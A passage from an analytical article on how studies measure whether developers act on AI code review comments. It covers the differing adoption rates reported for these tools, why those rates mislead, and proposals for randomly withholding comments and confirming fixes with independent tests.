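| Sun, Kuang and colleagues | 4,486 | A model judged that later changes addressed it | 0.9–19.2%, by tool | 60.0% |
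| Zhong and colleagues | 88,011 | The merged code moved towards the suggestion | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | 54,713 | Someone marked the thread as resolved | 54.8–72.9%, by tool | not measured |

Much of this variation probably comes from differences in definitions. The last two studies both include Copilot and Cursor, yet their overall shares are 16.6% and about 71%. Zhong and colleagues' restriction to comments with replacement code doesn't explain the gap, because Cynthia and colleagues found that developers accepted such comments more often than others (75.5% versus 64.6%). A developer can mark a thread as resolved just to clear it from the screen.

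Developers acted on human comments more often than on AI comments in all three studies that compared them. This may partly be because the human comments were better, but a colleague is also harder to ignore than a bot, especially if the developer needs that colleague's approval. Human and AI reviewers also comment on different things. The human suggestions that developers adopted most often (75.8%) shared knowledge about the project, such as the fact that a class had recently been renamed. AI reviewers rarely offered this kind of knowledge.

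### Defects and time to merge

None of these studies counted defects in the merged code. At Beko, 14 of 22 surveyed developers thought the bot had slightly improved code quality. Zhong and colleagues measured the size and complexity of files before and after each adopted suggestion. AI suggestions added an average of 0.24 lines, compared with 0.09 for human ones. Complexity rose slightly after AI suggestions and fell slightly after human ones. An extra line may be a necessary safety check, so this is weak evidence that the AI suggestions made the code worse.

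Only Cihan and colleagues measured the effect on speed. The average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes before the bot to 8 hours 20 minutes after. Two projects slowed down, while the third fell from 6 hours 6 minutes to 3 hours 7 minutes. Developers may have spent the extra time fixing real faults, or the slowdown may have had other causes, such as summer holidays.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Qodo, which sells AI code review, that 80% of pull requests receive no human comments when such a tool is in use. That figure means little without a baseline. At Beko, whose bot was built on Qodo's open-source software, human reviewers left an average of 0.31 comments per pull request before the bot was introduced, so at least 69% of pull requests had no human comments even then. Afterwards the average was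 0.28, a difference that could easily be chance.

Chowdhury and colleagues' own figures suggest the opposite, but they are no easier to interpret. Among pull requests written by AI coding agents, developers merged 45.2% of the 281 that only bots had commented on and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had. People may spend their time on changes they already expect to merge, and some of the bots were conventional security scanners. The researchers also link abandoned pull requests to the low quality of the bots' comments. But they rated only the comments on abandoned pull requests, so they can't show that the comments on merged ones were better.

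### How the rates mislead

A developer may change a flagged line without reading the comment, perhaps while adding a feature or answering a human reviewer. Sun, Kuang and colleagues' data suggest how common this could be. For the most successful tool, the file changed after about 45% of comments, but the changes addressed only 19.2% of them. For another tool, the figures were 50% and 6.5%. The outdated rate is based on changes to lines rather than whole files, so it should include fewer unrelated edits, but it cannot exclude them.

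Stricter measures miss real successes. Zhong and colleagues compare two pieces of code, each treated as a set of terms, with this formula:

similarity = terms in both / terms in the larger set

Suppose the original line is `return total / count`, which crashes when the count is zero. The AI reviewer suggests `return total / max(count, 1)`, but the developer writes `return total / count if count else 0`. If every word, number and symbol is a term, the new line has a similarity of 4/7 (0.57) to the original and 4/9 (0.44) to the suggestion. The suggestion counts as rejected, although it may have led the developer to fix the crash. This may be common, since developers had applied a different fix for 24.0% of a sample of 383 unadopted AI suggestions from conversations in which someone had replied.

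The mix of comments also affects the rate, because some are much easier to act on than others. A single rate counts a corrected typo and a fixed security flaw equally. At ByteDance, flagged lines changed after 31.5% of comments about spelling but only 11.5% of warnings about SQL injection, a flaw that lets attackers slip commands into a database. (The second figure is consistent with 3 of 26 warnings.) In Cynthia and colleagues' data, developers accepted 83.7% of the comments without an explanation, and most of these concerned documentation, layout or naming. But minor comments don't always do better. ByteDance's programmers acted on only 5.9% of comments about naming conventions, and Zhong and colleagues found almost identical adoption rates for AI suggestions about defects (16.7%) and general improvements (16.8%).

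A valid warning may also lead to no edit in the pull request. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in threads that nobody had marked as resolved. The developer had accepted the advice in 114 of them and put it off in 25, and 36 needed further discussion. One developer promised to fix the problem in a follow-up pull request, and a measure that checks only the current one would miss that fix. These discussions are unlikely to be typical of unresolved comments, since only about 7% of those comments had received any reply.

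In Zhong and colleagues' data, longer discussions were less likely to end in edits. When an AI agent reviewed human-written code, 19.1% of conversations ended in a related change after a person replied, but only 7.2% did after another exchange. People probably reply more when they disagree, so this doesn't show that discussion prevents fixes. A discussion that ended without an edit may still have been useful if it established that the code was right. A serious warning can also lead a team to abandon the whole pull request, and Zhong and colleagues' measure would count that warning as a failure.

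Finally, developers may follow wrong advice. At its best, ByteDance's system was right in 75% of its comments. If its programmers were as likely to act on wrong comments as on right ones, a quarter of the resulting changes would follow bad advice, and all of them would count as successes in the outdated rate. Developers do catch some errors, since incorrect code was the most common reason for rejection (28.7%) in Zhong and colleagues' sample of unadopted suggestions. Zhong and colleagues didn't check how many adopted suggestions were also incorrect.

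### Better ways to measure the effect

The simplest improvement would be to compare flagged lines with similar lines that received no comment. If 27% of flagged lines change and 15% of the others do, the comments can't account for the whole 27%. Even the difference of 12 percentage points may overstate the comments' effect, because a good critic picks out faulty lines, and developers would have changed some of those anyway.

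Randomly withholding comments would solve this problem. The AI reviewer would comment on every pull request as usual, but the system would hide its comments on a random half. Researchers could then compare how often the flagged lines changed in each half:

effect on edits = share changed when shown − share changed when withheld

Suppose developers change the flagged lines after seeing 270 of 1,000 comments, and also change the lines that 180 of 1,000 withheld comments would have flagged. The outdated rate for the comments they saw is 27%, but the comments caused only 9 percentage points of it. It would be better to withhold all the comments on a pull request than some of them, because a developer who reads one comment may fix the same fault elsewhere. The experiment could also measure time to merge and later defects. A company might reasonably exempt warnings about serious security flaws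 from being withheld.

Comparing cases where developers see the AI's comments with cases where the comments are withheld would show that comments cause edits, but not that the edits are improvements. If a comment flags a fault in how the program behaves, someone could write a test for it. If the test fails on the original code and passes on the revision, the problem was probably real and the edit fixed it. Existing tests would still have to pass, since the edit might have broken something else. If 100 of 1,000 comments shown lead to a fix confirmed in this way, and developers make 60 such fixes when another 1,000 comments are withheld, the AI reviewer has caused 40 confirmed fixes per 1,000 comments.

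A person or an independent model should write the tests, without seeing the suggested fix. If the critic wrote them, it could build the same misunderstanding into both the comment and the test. Correct code would then fail the test, and a developer who followed the bad advice would make it pass. Tests also can't assess comments about naming, documentation or design, which make up a large part of code review. Experts would have to judge edits of these kinds without knowing whether the developer had seen a comment.
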